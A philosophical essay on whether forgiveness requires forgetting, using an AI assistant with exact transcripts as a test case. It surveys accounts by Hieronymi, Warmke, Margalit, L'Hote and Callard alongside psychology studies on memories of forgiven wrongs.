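# Forgiveness, grudges and moral repair by agents that never forget

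## What forgiveness is and whether it requires forgetting

To forgive someone is to stop holding a wrong against them while still judging that it was wrong and that they were to blame. Time usually makes this easier for people, because their anger weakens and they think of the wrong less often. Time may not help an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for people, in this way. Its software can keep a word-for-word transcript of what a user or another agent did to it, and the transcript doesn't change over time. Whether such an agent could forgive anyone depends on what forgiveness is and whether it involves forgetting.

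Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to send an offer to his company's customers. The assistant asks whether his manager has approved the offer. She hasn't, but he says she has because he wants to finish the job before the weekend. The assistant sends it. Five months later, he tells the assistant that he lied about the approval and that he is sorry. The assistant still has the transcript, including his lie. What would it take for the assistant to forgive him?

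The word "has" describes the assistant's relation to the transcript a little loosely. A language model works on the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time. Most of an agent's past is stored outside the window, in files or a database. The agent's software selects records that seem relevant to a task and places them in the window, a step known as retrieval. The model also has trained weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. In an ordinary assistant these do not change between conversations, so the user's lie does not affect them unless the developer later trains the model on the transcript. Some systems store only a summary that the model wrote. The assumption from here on is that the stored record is exact, meaning that its content does not change with time or recall. The model may still misread the transcript, focus on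 the wrong line, or never receive it.

### Responses that resemble forgiveness

The assistant could get past the lie in ways that an onlooker might mistake for forgiveness. It might discover that the lie was justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* gives the example of a stranger who steps on your foot on purpose to warn you quietly of a pickpocket. Once you know why he did it, your anger goes and there is nothing to forgive. Or the assistant might excuse the user. If a colleague had told him that the manager approved, he passed on a falsehood through no fault of his own, and most philosophers hold that wholly excusing someone rules out forgiving them. To forgive the user, the assistant must still believe that he did wrong and was to blame for it.

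An assistant that answers the apology with "no problem at all" is probably minimising the lie rather than forgiving it. If the words mean anything, they mean that the lie did not matter. L'Hote's *Memory and the Scope of Personal Forgiveness* counts such minimising among the responses that make forgiveness unnecessary but are not forgiveness themselves. Condoning a wrong is similar. It means thinking the wrong acceptable or, in a looser sense, knowing that it was wrong but resisting it too weakly. In the looser sense, a victim can both forgive and condone an act by forgiving it too readily, which seems to be a constant risk for software trained to be agreeable.

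A pardon comes from an authority and cancels a penalty. If the company had suspended the user's access, an administrator could restore it without asking the assistant and without forgiving anybody. Forgiveness belongs, on the commonest view, to the victim alone. So the assistant could at most forgive the lie that the user told it, and the manager whose approval he invented would have her own forgiveness to give or refuse. (Whether software can be a victim in the full sense is a question that the example leaves open.)

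Reconciliation, the resumption of a relationship after a wrong, can happen without forgiveness. A frightened victim may go back to the person who hurt her and still resent him every day. An assistant that cannot refuse a user will resume work with him after he lies to it, so its return to work is poor evidence that it has forgiven him. Most philosophers also think that a victim can forgive a dangerous repeat offender and still keep well away from him.

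Forgiving someone is also separate from trusting them again. L'Hote describes a woman whose friend betrays a confidence; she can forgive him and still tell him less in future. Likewise, the assistant might forgive the user but put the question directly to his manager next time, to protect itself against a repeat. If it also answered his unrelated requests curtly or put less effort into them, it would be holding a grudge, which is a lasting disposition to treat someone worse because of a past wrong, beyond what protection against a repeat requires.

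### What changes when someone forgives

Suppose, then, that the assistant finds no justification or excuse for the lie and thinks it mattered. Philosophers broadly agree that a forgiver no longer holds the wrong against the wrongdoer, but they disagree about nearly every aspect of what that means.

The oldest answer is that forgiveness is a change in the victim's feelings. It goes back to Bishop Joseph Butler. Later writers commonly cite his sermons of 1726 for the view that forgiving means giving up resentment, though he seems to have ruled out only revenge and to have allowed proportionate anger to continue. Resentment is anger at someone for having wronged you, and it includes the judgement that they were to blame. Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, points out that a pill that removed resentment would not produce forgiveness, because people resent for reasons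 and a forgiver has to have an answer to those reasons. She says the forgiver must keep three judgements: that the act was a serious wrong, that the wrongdoer belongs to the moral community and one may expect better of her, and that the victim ought not to suffer such treatment. Someone who shrugs that these things happen all the time gives up the first judgement. Someone who says you can't expect any better of her gives up the second, and someone who asks what right they have to be angry, given their own record, gives up the third. Hieronymi sees resentment as a protest based on all three judgements, so an account of forgiveness has to explain how someone can drop the protest and keep the judgements.

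Her model for a solution is the way an excuse works. Indignation rests on a judgement that someone did wrong; a good excuse overturns the judgement, and in a well-functioning person the indignation goes with it, with no need to manage one's feelings. Forgiveness needs a reason that acts on resentment in the same way and leaves the blame in place. The reason Hieronymi settles on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her, is that the wrong has ceased to convey a threatening message. While nobody has disowned it, the user's lie implies that one may lie to the assistant when it is convenient. His apology takes that back, and there is nothing left to protest against. (Whether a reason for anger can lapse with no such answer is a separate dispute.)

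An exact record does not prevent any of this. It preserves the facts on which the three judgements rest, and it holds the apology as well as the lie. To forgive, the assistant would have to change its stance towards the user because of the apology. If a developer instead turned down a setting that controls how warily it writes to the user, that would be equivalent to the pill. The larger difficulty is that the assistant may have no resentment to give up. If it feels nothing, then on a strict reading it is capable only of functional forgiveness, which means returning to cooperative behaviour after a wrong, whatever the agent does or does not feel.

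Philosophers have already debated whether institutions can forgive. Charles Griswold denies that a group of people can, since it cannot feel resentment as a group. Others reply that forgiveness requires only weighing the evidence of remorse, resolving to withhold further blame and keeping that resolution, all of which a government or company with a proper structure can do. By that standard, an AI agent could also forgive, provided that its resolutions last from one session to the next.

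Not everybody accepts Hieronymi's conditions even for human beings. In *Inarticulate Forgiveness*, O'Hagan (2019) objects to the requirement that forgivers lose their resentment through a change in judgement they could put into words. The dispute is over indirect methods, such as reflecting on the wrongdoer's bad childhood until the anger subsides. Luke Russell goes further and finds the idea of a forgiveness pill coherent. If he is right, the developer's setting might produce forgiveness after all, so long as the assistant still judged that the user had lied and was to blame.

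Warmke (2014), in *The Economic Model of Forgiveness*, starts from what the two parties may demand of each other. If a guest breaks his host's vase, he owes her for it. If she tells him not to worry, she gives up her right to ask for the money. Similarly, if Julia deceives Otto and causes him to miss picking up his daughter from school, she owes him an explanation and an apology, and perhaps some way of making it up to him. When Otto forgives her, he releases her from what she owes him personally (an idea Dana Nelkin suggested in 2013) and gives up certain rights to blame her. He should no longer ask for apologies, or bring the matter up to make her feel bad or to win an argument. He may still protest against the deception in a fitting context, and he may decline to resume the relationship. Warmke insists only that there is a line between what forgiveness rules out and what it permits. Where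 that line falls depends on factors such as the seriousness of the wrong and the sincerity of the apology.

Warmke supports the model with an example in which Otto tells Julia that he forgives her, then comes back the next day resentful. He demands an apology and tells her that anyone with an ounce of dignity would offer to drive his daughter home for six months. Because he has forgiven her, he is no longer free to make these demands. Warmke argues that a change in Otto's feelings cannot explain this, since people get over boredom and jealousy without changing what anybody owes, whereas cancelling a debt does change what is owed.

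This account seems the most practical for an agent with exact records, because a creditor can cancel a debt without destroying the record of it. The assistant would have to store a record of its forgiveness next to the record of the lie, and its software could never retrieve the second without the first. Otherwise the assistant would be like Otto, reading about the lie every morning and asking the user to make amends. The assistant would also need a claim of its own to waive, and it may have none, since the user may owe his apology to the company.

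The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several more general objections to the debt model. A victim can forgive someone who has already apologised and made full amends, though it is hard to say what debt remains. People can also forgive silently, or sincerely say "I forgive you" and later find that they have not.

Margalit (2002), in *The Ethics of Memory*, finds two pictures of forgiveness in the Bible. In one, God blots out a sin and forgets it absolutely. In the other, God covers up the sin, which remains underneath. Margalit compares these to two ways of getting rid of a bad sentence, deleting it or crossing it out so that the words stay legible. He argues that human forgiveness is crossing out. A judge who ordered jurors to forget inadmissible evidence would only fix it in their minds, so she tells them not to use it in justifying their verdict. In the same way, the forgiver decides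 to treat the injury as inadmissible. Margalit uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's term "exclusionary reason" for this, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons, in this case a reason not to act on a wrong that one still remembers.

The assistant, then, would have to keep the transcript but not use the lie as a reason when deciding how to treat the user. It is not entirely clear how much this excludes, because Margalit writes at one point that the injury is no longer a reason for action, and at another that the forgiver renounces reasons for hostile or cold behaviour. On the broad reading, a forgiving assistant could not even check the next approval with the manager. On the narrow reading, it could check as long as it was not curt, which fits better with the view that one can forgive without trusting again. In the comparison with the jury, Margalit concedes that the judge cannot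 ask for the evidence to have no influence on the jurors, only that they keep it out of their reasons. The same problem arises with a transcript in a context window, since the model may cite nothing from it and still write a cooler reply because it is there.

Margalit himself raises the objection that a policy of disregarding an injury sounds like a pardon, whereas forgiveness is supposed to be a change of heart, complete only when no resentment is left. He answers that the forgiver has a second-order desire (a desire about her own desires) not to act on the resentment she still feels. She can adopt the policy at once, though the resentment may fade only later or not at all. When all has gone well, she remembers the event and her anger without feeling the anger again. This is emotional fading, in which a memory provokes weaker feelings but keeps its factual content. An agent has no guarantee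 of anything similar, because the model reads the lie as if for the first time whenever retrieval puts the transcript in its context window.

Margalit argues that forgiving cannot consist in forgetting, partly because nobody can forget at will, any more than one can obey an instruction not to think of a white elephant. That reason does not carry over to machines, because an agent with permission to edit its own files can forget by deleting the transcript. If blotting out is still the wrong model of forgiveness for such an agent, it must be because even deliberate forgetting is not the same as forgiving.

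### Whether forgetting helps or prevents forgiveness

L'Hote argues that if forgetting were enough for forgiveness, a person with total amnesia would have forgiven everyone for everything. Someone hit on the head hard enough to lose all memory of the attack would have forgiven it at once, while someone hit less hard, who still remembered it, would not. An assistant whose operator wipes its files after the lie is in the first victim's position. When the user comes to apologise, it doesn't know what he is talking about. Margalit finds the same distinction in Genesis, where Rebecca sends Jacob away until his brother Esau's anger has cooled and Esau has forgotten what Jacob did to him. This may restore peace between the brothers without Esau having forgiven Jacob.

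L'Hote concludes from such cases that to forgive a wrong, you must explicitly remember it as a wrong. She calls this the explicit memory imperative. A belief about the past is enough, without replaying the scene, provided that the belief is conscious when you forgive and figures in your change of attitude. The memory must also be true, since on her view nobody can forgive a person for something that person did not do. Some philosophers disagree and think one can forgive an innocent person by mistake. L'Hote argues for the strongest form of the imperative but remains neutral between it and weaker versions, on which explicit memory belongs to the ideal case or to one important kind of forgiveness. Much of the field agrees with her main point. Alice MacLachlan, who denies that forgiving must end angry feelings, still thinks it makes no sense to say "I forgive you, and I think you did nothing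 ...".

An agent does not meet this requirement just by keeping an exact record. The wrong is in view, in anything like L'Hote's sense, only when the transcript has been retrieved into the context window and the model has read it as a lie rather than as the log of a mailing (leaving aside whether a language model is conscious of what it reads). Until then, the agent is not in a position to forgive the lie, even if it has stored every word of it for years.

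L'Hote considers how much a person must remember about a wrong to forgive it. He imagines Martin, whose father abused him as a child. Martin remembers the shouting and shoving, has forgotten that his father locked him in a closet, never knew that it was his father who wrecked his school project, and wrongly believes that his father killed his pet frog. If Martin only had to know that someone had wronged him somehow, he could forgive without any idea of what he was forgiving. But he could forgive almost nothing if he had to know, completely and accurately, everything that made the acts wrong. L'Hote looks for a requirement between these two extremes and leaves open exactly what it is.

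An exact record deals with the lapses and distortions that make up half of Martin's difficulty, but it can't supply what the forgiver never knew. The transcript shows that the user claimed an approval he did not have, but not whether he told the same lie in other conversations that this assistant never saw. L'Hote describes a similar human case, in which a man forgives his partner's affair and then learns that it was the latest in a long series. On the stricter reading of L'Hote's requirement, he had not forgiven even that affair, because he had not known it was one of many.

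The imperative also rules out forgiveness in advance, since nobody can remember a wrong that hasn't happened yet. This matters for software agents because a developer could easily give one a standing instruction to forgive all users whatever they do. Nicolas Cornell argues that people can forgive a wrong before it happens. L'Hote thinks that what people have in mind in such cases is a readiness to forgive, which may prove unnecessary or may fail if the wrong hurts more than expected. On this view, the instruction gives the agent a disposition to forgive, but the agent still has to forgive each wrong as it comes.

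In a 2014 book, by contrast, Jeffrey Blustein recommends a kind of forgetting. He is concerned with rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over a wrong, its causes and its consequences. Rumination feeds anger, and lasting anger is incompatible with forgiveness, so the ruminator has to stop. Blustein counts stopping as forgetting because he defines forgetting as making a memory less accessible to consciousness relative to other memories. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he nonetheless agrees with his opponents that remembering the wrong is essential to forgiving it, that a self-respecting victim will go on recalling it with some pain, and that prudence also requires this painful recall, since a victim whose heart had wholly changed might be open to being wronged again.

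L'Hote replies to Blustein that the obstacle to forgiveness is the attitude that often accompanies frequent recall, not the recall itself. Suppose Isaiah promised to pick Breonna up from the airport and left her stranded. If she talks about it for months, we might reasonably doubt that she has forgiven him. But she might be a philosopher who uses the case in writing about forgiveness, an artist who works it into her pictures, or someone who loves Isaiah and takes an interest in everything about him. She can recall the incident as easily as someone who ruminates on it, yet she need not hold it against him. People with near-total recall of their own lives, if they forgive at all, must do so while remembering the wrong clearly. L'Hote grants that a person who thinks only of the wrong cannot forgive it, because she has no time to think of anything else, but adds that the same would be true of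 a person who could think only about the pilot light on the stove.

As a point about what forgiveness is, L'Hote's reply looks right. Blustein may still be correct about what makes forgiving easier for creatures in whom recall and anger tend to arrive together. His reviewer brings out the limits of turning the memory down. Someone who thinks only now and then, and quite mildly, of the book her neighbour stole, but who concludes each time that he is selfish and that she deserved better, has some reason to doubt that she has forgiven him. And Russell proposes to read "forgive and forget" as forgive, and then eventually forget, which puts the forgetting safely after the event. (For an agent, losing the record might mean losing the forgiveness along with it.)

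Accessibility and attitude are easier to separate in an agent than in a person. Accessibility depends on retrieval, and engineers can have the software rank old grievances low, so that the transcript of the lie turns up only when someone asks about that mailing. This is close to what Blustein means by forgetting, though nothing is deleted from the store. But an assistant that has the lie in its context window every day, because an auditor wants it there, could still treat the user no worse than protection requires, and one that retrieved it only once a year could still hold it against him then. The pilot light also has a counterpart here, because a context window is finite and old transcripts may leave no room for the apology.

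## People who forgive wrongs they remember in detail

Nima Veiseh has highly superior autobiographical memory, a rare condition in which people remember what they did on most days since childhood or adolescence. *The Disintegration of the Persistence of Memory*, an essay on forgetting, quotes him on the advice to forgive and forget. Forgetting is "a luxury I don't have", he says, so he has to learn to forgive. Veiseh evidently thinks a person can forgive a wrong and still remember its details, but his remark doesn't show whether he has managed to do so.

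Others with the condition say that old hurts stay fresh. Jill Price, the first person diagnosed with it, said on This American Life's *In Defense of Ignorance* (2016) that she was "still pissed about stuff from when I was five", as the Australian website Mamamia reports, and she thought this ridiculous. Sy (2016), in *forgiving without forgetting*, mentions a woman from the same broadcast who was still upset with her mother over something from nearly 50 years earlier. This may also be Price, who was 50 at the time. Dutton (2018), in *‘She’s afflicted by these memories… they flood her’*, interviewed Rebecca Sharrock, an Australian who relives bad experiences. Sharrock says she still reasons as an adult when this happens, but feels the emotions of the age she was at the time.

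It is tempting to conclude that people who cannot forget cannot let go either. Price's childhood resentments are a poor example, though, because they are older than her unusual memory. She told Rodriguez McRobbie (2019), in *Total Recall*, that her brain "snapped" when she was eight and a half, and her recall of every date begins in 1980, when she was 14. She remembered a good deal before then, but plenty of people with ordinary memories are still angry about something that happened when they were five. Nor do most people with the condition complain of it. Michael Yassa, who studies them at the University of California, Irvine, told Dutton that the majority of his participants consider their memory a blessing. (They were talking about memory in general, so they may still bear grudges.)

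People with the condition also go over their memories far more than others do. Price runs through every 4 October she can remember while she dries her hair. In a 2012 study at Irvine, most participants had obsessive habits, and those with the best memories tended to be the most obsessive. If someone with the condition stays angry for decades, the cause may be this constant rehearsal rather than how much they remember.

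Even these people's memories are not exact. Rodriguez McRobbie reports that they were right 87% of the time when researchers could check their memories against other evidence. In a later experiment, they were as likely as anyone else to say they had seen film footage that does not exist. They differ from other people mainly in how slowly they forget. After a week they recall no more than anyone else, but over the following months and years other people forget far more. The interviews suggest, at most, that some people who remember a wrong in detail stay angry and others do not. To find out what changes when someone forgives, researchers have to compare forgiven wrongs with unforgiven ones.

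### Memories of forgiven and unforgiven wrongs

Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *The Emotional Impact of Forgiveness on Autobiographical Memories of Past Wrongdoings*, tested two hypotheses about how forgiving changes a memory. The first, episodic fading, is that both the details and the feelings fade. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn’t reshape memories*, describes how this is supposed to happen. People think less about a wrong they have forgiven, so the memory loses detail and, with it, some of its emotional charge. The second hypothesis, emotional fading, is that mainly the feelings fade. Both predict that forgiven wrongs will be less painful to remember, so the way to tell them apart is to test whether people also remember those wrongs less vividly.

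In a pilot and three further online studies, 1,479 people, most of them in the United States, described real occasions on which someone had wronged them, either someone they had since forgiven or someone they had not. The most common wrongs were infidelity and fights between friends or colleagues. In the pilot and Study 1, participants filled in a standard questionnaire on how vivid the memory was, how much sensory detail it had and how clearly they could place things in the scene. They also rated how intense and how negative their feelings were when it happened and now. Participants remembered forgiven and unforgiven wrongs equally vividly, but the forgiven ones provoked weaker and less negative feelings.

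Study 2 replicated the result and also covered wrongs that participants had committed. Participants who had been forgiven also had milder feelings, but the difference was larger on average for those who had forgiven someone else, according to the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research. In Study 3, participants also answered questions about their attitude to the wrongdoer. Those who felt calmer when they recalled a forgiven wrong had less desire for revenge, less inclination to avoid the wrongdoer and more goodwill. Dolan reports that these attitudes were related to participants' current feelings, not to the feelings they remembered having at the time.

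Participants thought and talked about forgiven wrongs as often as unforgiven ones. This is some evidence against the episodic fading account, and perhaps against Blustein's view that a forgiver has to stop going over the wrong, although a person can think about a wrong often without brooding on it. Participants also rated forgiven wrongs as slightly less wrong, so some of them may have been partly excusing the wrongdoer or playing the matter down rather than forgiving. That does not explain the milder feelings, which remained after the researchers controlled for the ratings of wrongness.

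*Memories of forgiven wrongs* (Fernández-Miranda, Faul and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 1,007 participants, in which forgiven wrongs were less painful to recall than unforgiven ones but no less detailed. The difference in pain held whether or not the wrongdoer was close to the victim and whether or not the wrong was severe. This matters because people may find it easier to forgive close friends and small wrongs, and those memories might be less painful anyway. Participants also remembered forgiven and unforgiven wrongs as having provoked similar emotions at the time. Forgiveness was more strongly related to motives such as avoidance and benevolence in close relationships and after serious wrongs.

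The same laboratory has begun to measure physical responses to remembered wrongs. At a conference in March 2026, Fernández-Miranda, Faul and colleagues presented *Phenomenological and physiological differences between forgiven and not forgiven remembered wrongdoings*, a study of American students and Colombian victims of severe war crimes. Each person silently recalled two neutral or pleasant events and two wrongs while instruments recorded the electrical activity of the skin and of two facial muscles, one used for frowning and one for smiling. In both countries, wrongs that participants had largely forgiven felt less negative than those they had not, but the memories did not differ in detail.

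The activity of the frowning muscle was unexpected given the ratings. When people recalled a wrong they had largely forgiven, the muscle was strongly active at first, then relaxed as they kept thinking about it. The researchers suggest that participants may have been regulating their emotions. If so, "fading" is a slightly misleading word, because forgivers still have the reaction and deal with it each time. However, this result comes from a conference poster and would need to be replicated before one could rely on it.

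None of these studies establishes that forgiving makes the feelings fade. The causation could run the other way, since it is easier to forgive someone once your anger has faded, or an apology might produce both the forgiveness and the calm. The method behind the vividness finding may also miss the strongest cases of episodic fading, because participants asked to describe a wrong they have forgiven can't choose one they have forgotten. And the questionnaire measures how detailed a memory feels. A participant could rate her memory of a quarrel as highly detailed even if half of it was wrong, and nobody had a transcript to check it against.

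### Experiments in which people forgive on instruction

Experiments in which researchers tell people to forgive can test whether forgiving causes forgetting, and one such experiment found that it did. Lichtenfeld, Buechner and colleagues (2015), in *Forgive and Forget*, distinguish decisional forgiveness, a resolution to give up revenge and avoidance, from emotional forgiveness, in which feelings such as empathy replace the hostile ones. Someone who has only decided to forgive may still resent the wrongdoer, which psychologists call hollow forgiveness.

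Forty-two women studying at a German university read about a fellow student who had either left the work on a group presentation to the others or taken the credit for someone else's idea. They saw 20 words describing the student's character, each for one second. Ten words fitted the offence they had read about (such as "lazy" for the student who did no work), and ten fitted only the other offence. For the next 45 seconds, one group resolved to behave well towards the student and not take revenge. Another group wished her well and tried to feel empathy, and a control group thought about how they themselves would react. After two minutes of arithmetic, everybody had 30 seconds to write down as many of the words as they could.

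The women who had tried to feel empathy recalled an average of 1.64 of the ten offence-related words, compared with 2.53 for those who had only resolved to behave well and 2.54 for the control group. The empathy group differed from the other two by about one standard deviation, which counts as large but is less than one word. The groups did not differ significantly on the ten unrelated words. Deciding to forgive therefore affected memory no more than not forgiving at all.

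Lichtenfeld and colleagues conclude that emotional forgiveness makes people forget the bad traits they ascribe to an offender but doesn't affect their memory of the offence. The claim about traits is based on groups of 13 to 15 women, and the researchers call for a larger replication. The data don't establish the claim about the offence, because the memory test covered only the trait words and not the story. It is also unclear whether forgiveness caused the forgetting. Wishing someone well for 45 seconds takes your mind off her faults, and that alone might make a word like "lazy" harder to recall a few minutes later.

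Another experiment suggests that forgiving a wrong makes it easier to forget on purpose. Its 30 participants imagined wrongs such as infidelity, slander and theft and said whether they would forgive them. According to Lichtenfeld and colleagues, participants were later told to avoid thinking about some of the wrongs, and among these they forgot more of the ones they had forgiven. MacLeod, one of the researchers, says in *What science tells us about forgiving and forgetting* (2015) that forgiving can itself lead people to forget the offence, but the experiment does not show that they forget without trying.

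Wu, Broom and colleagues (2026), in *Forgiveness Updates Interpersonal Memories to Be Less Negative*, propose that people "forgive and update". Participants in a brain scanner looked at pictures they believed two other people had picked for them. Most of the pictures were highly unpleasant, though the choosers could apparently have picked neutral ones. One chooser then apologised, while the other was nonchalant. Participants looked at the pictures again, with instructions to forgive the chooser who had apologised and simply to view the other's pictures. On a second day they rated all the pictures again.

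Forgiving made the pictures seem less negative, and the effect lasted into the second day. The researchers also compared patterns of brain activity to see whether the thoughts participants had while forgiving came back when they reconsidered the pictures. They examined several regions, including some associated with emotion and self-control. They found signs of these thoughts returning in a region associated with working out what other people think and in another associated with memory for events. They interpret this to mean that forgivers come to understand why the person acted as they did, and that this understanding becomes part of the memory.

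It is hard to say how much of this was due to forgiving, because participants forgave only the person who had apologised, and the apology might have softened them by itself. The main analysis also covers only 23 people. It excludes another 14 who completed the experiment but correctly suspected that the choosers were not real, because the researchers reasoned that forgiveness requires a real person to forgive.

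The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Fernández-Miranda and colleagues asked how vivid a real wrong felt in memory. Lichtenfeld and colleagues counted words for a fictional student's character, and Wu and colleagues asked people to rate pictures in front of them. If a colleague once took credit for your idea, you might no longer think of the word "selfish" when his name comes up, and might have a kinder view of why he did it, yet still picture the meeting as clearly as ever. All of the findings would be true of you.

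The delays also differ. A word that people cannot recall after two minutes of arithmetic may come back to them that evening, so the German experiment is weak evidence about lasting forgetting. Wu and colleagues waited until a second day because new information takes time to settle into memory, but grudges can last for decades. The participants who recalled real wrongs had lived with them for longer, but the researchers could not control what they had forgotten in the meantime. A better test would follow people from soon after a real wrong and include an independent account of what happened.

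### How anger fades with time

Feelings about the past tend to improve whether or not anybody forgives. Psychologists call this the fading affect bias, which the John Templeton Foundation describes as memories becoming more positive the further back the event lies. Michael McCullough and his colleagues have studied how motives such as revenge and avoidance decline after an offence. Wu and colleagues cite 2003 work by McCullough's group as showing that the reduction in bad feeling that comes with forgiveness grows over time. Someone who says "I forgive you" may therefore be well into the process of forgiving but not yet finished.

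It is less clear why forgiving and fading go together. According to the Foundation, the 2025 researchers speculate that forgivers spend less time reliving the wrong, which allows the ordinary fading to happen. Their data give this little support, since participants thought about forgiven wrongs as often as unforgiven ones. Lichtenfeld and colleagues describe a study of attitudes to the attacks of 11 September 2001 that fits the idea better. People who had forgiven the attackers, or were trying to, had fewer intrusive thoughts and ruminated less than people who were unsure about forgiving or opposed to it. Forgivers may think about the wrong just as often but more often by choice, which a question about frequency would not detect.

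Anger that merely wears off is not yet forgiveness. McCarroll and Dings (2023), in *Putting the Past into Perspective. Remembering, Reappraising, and Forgiving*, discuss this with reference to the philosopher Santiago Amaya, a co-author of the 2026 study of closeness and severity. Amaya thinks that forgivers distance themselves from their anger, so that it no longer moves them to act, and that they must do so for a reason, such as the wrongdoer's guilt. McCarroll and Dings reply that a victim who goes on remembering the event in the same way is likely to feel the same emotions again. She also has to reappraise it, by thinking about it more abstractly, and she may then come to see the scene in memory as an onlooker would. (They concede that an onlooker's view can sometimes make rumination worse.)

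The questionnaires may not distinguish forgiveness from anger that has faded with time. A woman who forgave her sister because the sister was sorry and a woman whose anger ran out might give the same ratings, and both might say that they have forgiven. The evidence fits the view that people can forgive what they remember clearly, but we don't yet know how much of their calm comes from forgiving and how much from the passing of time.

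### What an agent with exact records would lack

When the user in the earlier example apologised for his lie five months later, the AI assistant still had a word-for-word record of it. Evidence from humans suggests that this is not much of an obstacle to forgiveness, because people who have forgiven a wrong say they remember it as vividly as people who have not.

The assistant's response does not gradually weaken. A person's anger will probably be milder after five months even if she does nothing about it. Unless the developer has retrained its model, the assistant is as likely to write a cold reply to the same text in the fifth month as on the first day. It can take the passage of time into account only if its context window contains a date and it treats the date as relevant. Even then, it would be inferring something from the date, whereas a person's anger can weaken without her inferring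 anything.

A person's response to a wrong can change even if the record of it does not. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, people saw the same pictures on two different days and found them less unpleasant after hearing an apology and trying to forgive. Wu and colleagues describe the memory as now including the reasons for forgiving. An agent could have something similar if its software always retrieved a user's lie together with the apology for it. Experiments on people cannot show whether a language model would then treat the user any better.

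The German experiment suggests another way an agent might come closer to human forgivers. The words the women forgot were judgments of a person's character. An agent's software may store such judgments too, for instance a note saying "this user is dishonest" that the model wrote when it summarised the conversation. The software could delete the note and keep the transcript, so no detail of the event would be lost. The model might well reach the same judgment the next time it read the transcript, but it would have to base that judgment on what the user did, including the apology.

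An agent can also come close to decisional forgiveness, since its software can store a resolution not to retaliate and retrieve it whenever the user returns. In a person, such a resolution is hollow if the resentment continues. It's hard to say whether an agent's would be, since the agent may have no resentment. But if its replies to the user are still colder than before the wrong, the resolution has failed in practice.

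Agents are most like Price and Sharrock when memories come up without being sought. Michael Anderson, a Cambridge neuroscientist, told Dutton that when Price looks at a tree she gets ten memories about a tree. Software that retrieves records by their similarity to the current conversation does much the same, and might bring up the lie whenever the user mentions a mailing. Developers can make an agent retrieve such records less often, while Price has no way to limit her memories.

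## The argument that a reason for anger never expires

Anger usually weakens with time, but the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that the reason for it does not. She made this argument in a chapter called *The Reason to Be Angry Forever* and again in *On Anger*, a 2020 essay for Boston Review. Stone (2020), a critic of the essay, gives the central case as one in which I steal something from you and later apologise, pay you back and promise never to do it again. It is still true that I took what was yours and should not have. Those two facts were your reason for anger, so you have as much reason after my apology as you had before. Cohen and Chasman, who edited the issue, take her to be suggesting that perhaps we shouldn't let our anger go.

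The argument also assumes that a fact that gives you a reason for anger keeps giving you that reason for as long as it is a fact. Na'aman, in *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, calls this the stability of fitting reasons and finds that much recent philosophy of grief, regret and resentment relies on it. The assumption is less obvious than it sounds, because the fact that nobody can undo a theft doesn't mean the theft must always call for the same response.

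An emotion is "fitting", in the narrow sense used here, if it presents its object correctly, as fear does when there is a bear in the alley. A fitting emotion can still be a bad idea. A cruel joke may be funny even though it would be wrong to laugh, and it is unwise to tremble in front of the bear. Callard's argument is about whether anger stays fitting. Stone remarks that anyone who discovers a new rationalisation for vengeance and grudges should keep it to themselves, which may be good advice but doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. In *Anger Management*, Callard accepts that there are reasons not to be angry as well as reasons to be, so you could have a permanent reason for anger and a better reason to drop it.

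### Why an exact record is a good test

If the argument is sound, a person who calms down after an apology still has her reason for anger. She has only become tired or distracted, or decided that staying angry is not worth it. This explanation is hard to rule out in people, because their anger is usually already fading by the time anyone apologises.

The case of the AI assistant whose user lied about his manager's approval is simpler, because the assistant's response to the lie does not weaken with time. Fatigue therefore could not explain why it stopped objecting. If it stops, either somebody has changed its settings or it has gained a reason to stop, and anyone who disagrees with Callard should be able to say what that reason is. The assistant may feel no anger, but the argument can still be applied to how it responds to the lie, such as by protesting, asking for an apology or answering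 coldly.

On Callard's view, a person who has forgotten a theft still has reason to be angry about it but fails to notice. The assistant's exact record therefore makes its reason for anger harder to miss, but no stronger than a forgetful victim's.

Two replies in Boston Review question how much follows from the fact that the past can't change. Herman compares the theft to wood rot in a window frame. She is upset when she finds the rot, but the feeling recedes once she has the window repaired. Staying upset forever would make no sense, even though it will always be true that the wood was rotten. So the reason for anger can't be permanent just because the theft is in the past. Callard also has to hold that an apology, unlike a carpenter's repair, does nothing to mitigate the wrong.

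Bloom, in *Choosing Violence*, objects that anger is more than an acknowledgement that something happened. It is also a motive, connected to a desire for vengeance, as Callard herself emphasises. This matters for the assistant because its transcript already acknowledges the lie, and will do so for as long as the file exists. Someone who wants the assistant to be cold to the user as well needs a further argument. (Callard might supply one. Cameron and Spring report that she regards the tendency of angry people to hold grudges and to punish as a moral feature of anger rather than a defect.)

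### Apologies and other new facts

Hieronymi argues that a victim who resents a past wrong is protesting against a threatening claim it still makes about how people may treat her, so the reason for her resentment is not simply the act itself. The victim's three judgements about the act, the wrongdoer and herself together imply a fourth, that the act makes this claim. The claim stands until an apology, punishment, restitution or condemnation by others marks the act as wrong. When the wrongdoer apologises and renounces what he did, he takes back the claim, so the fourth judgement is no longer true, though the other three still are.

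She uses a marriage vow to show how an event's significance can change when the facts do not. If your spouse leaves you, you will probably think of your wedding vows very differently, but you need not revise your view of what your spouse meant when making them. Likewise, the assistant can still believe that the user knew he had no approval and lied to finish before the weekend, while his apology changes what the lie now implies about how he may treat the assistant. This reply does not require the assistant to forget anything.

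Someone on Callard's side could answer that the assistant was objecting to the lie itself, not to a message it conveyed, and that the fact that he lied remains. Hieronymi partly concedes this. When the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked her whether protest is the whole point of anger, she replied that other kinds of anger, such as frustration, might reasonably survive an apology, but that her account covers only resentment. Callard and Hieronymi may therefore disagree partly because they have different emotions in mind.

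Callard's view is also milder than her title suggests. Na'aman reports that she thinks a victim may rationally stop caring about a wrong once the wrongdoer has acknowledged it and the two have restored their moral relationship. In *The fitting resolution of anger* (2020), he calls this account promising but says she does not explain how it avoids her own criticism of Hieronymi. The theft remains a fact after an acknowledgement, just as it does after an apology. If an acknowledgement can make it rational for the victim to stop caring, it is unclear why an apology could not make it rational for her to stop being angry.

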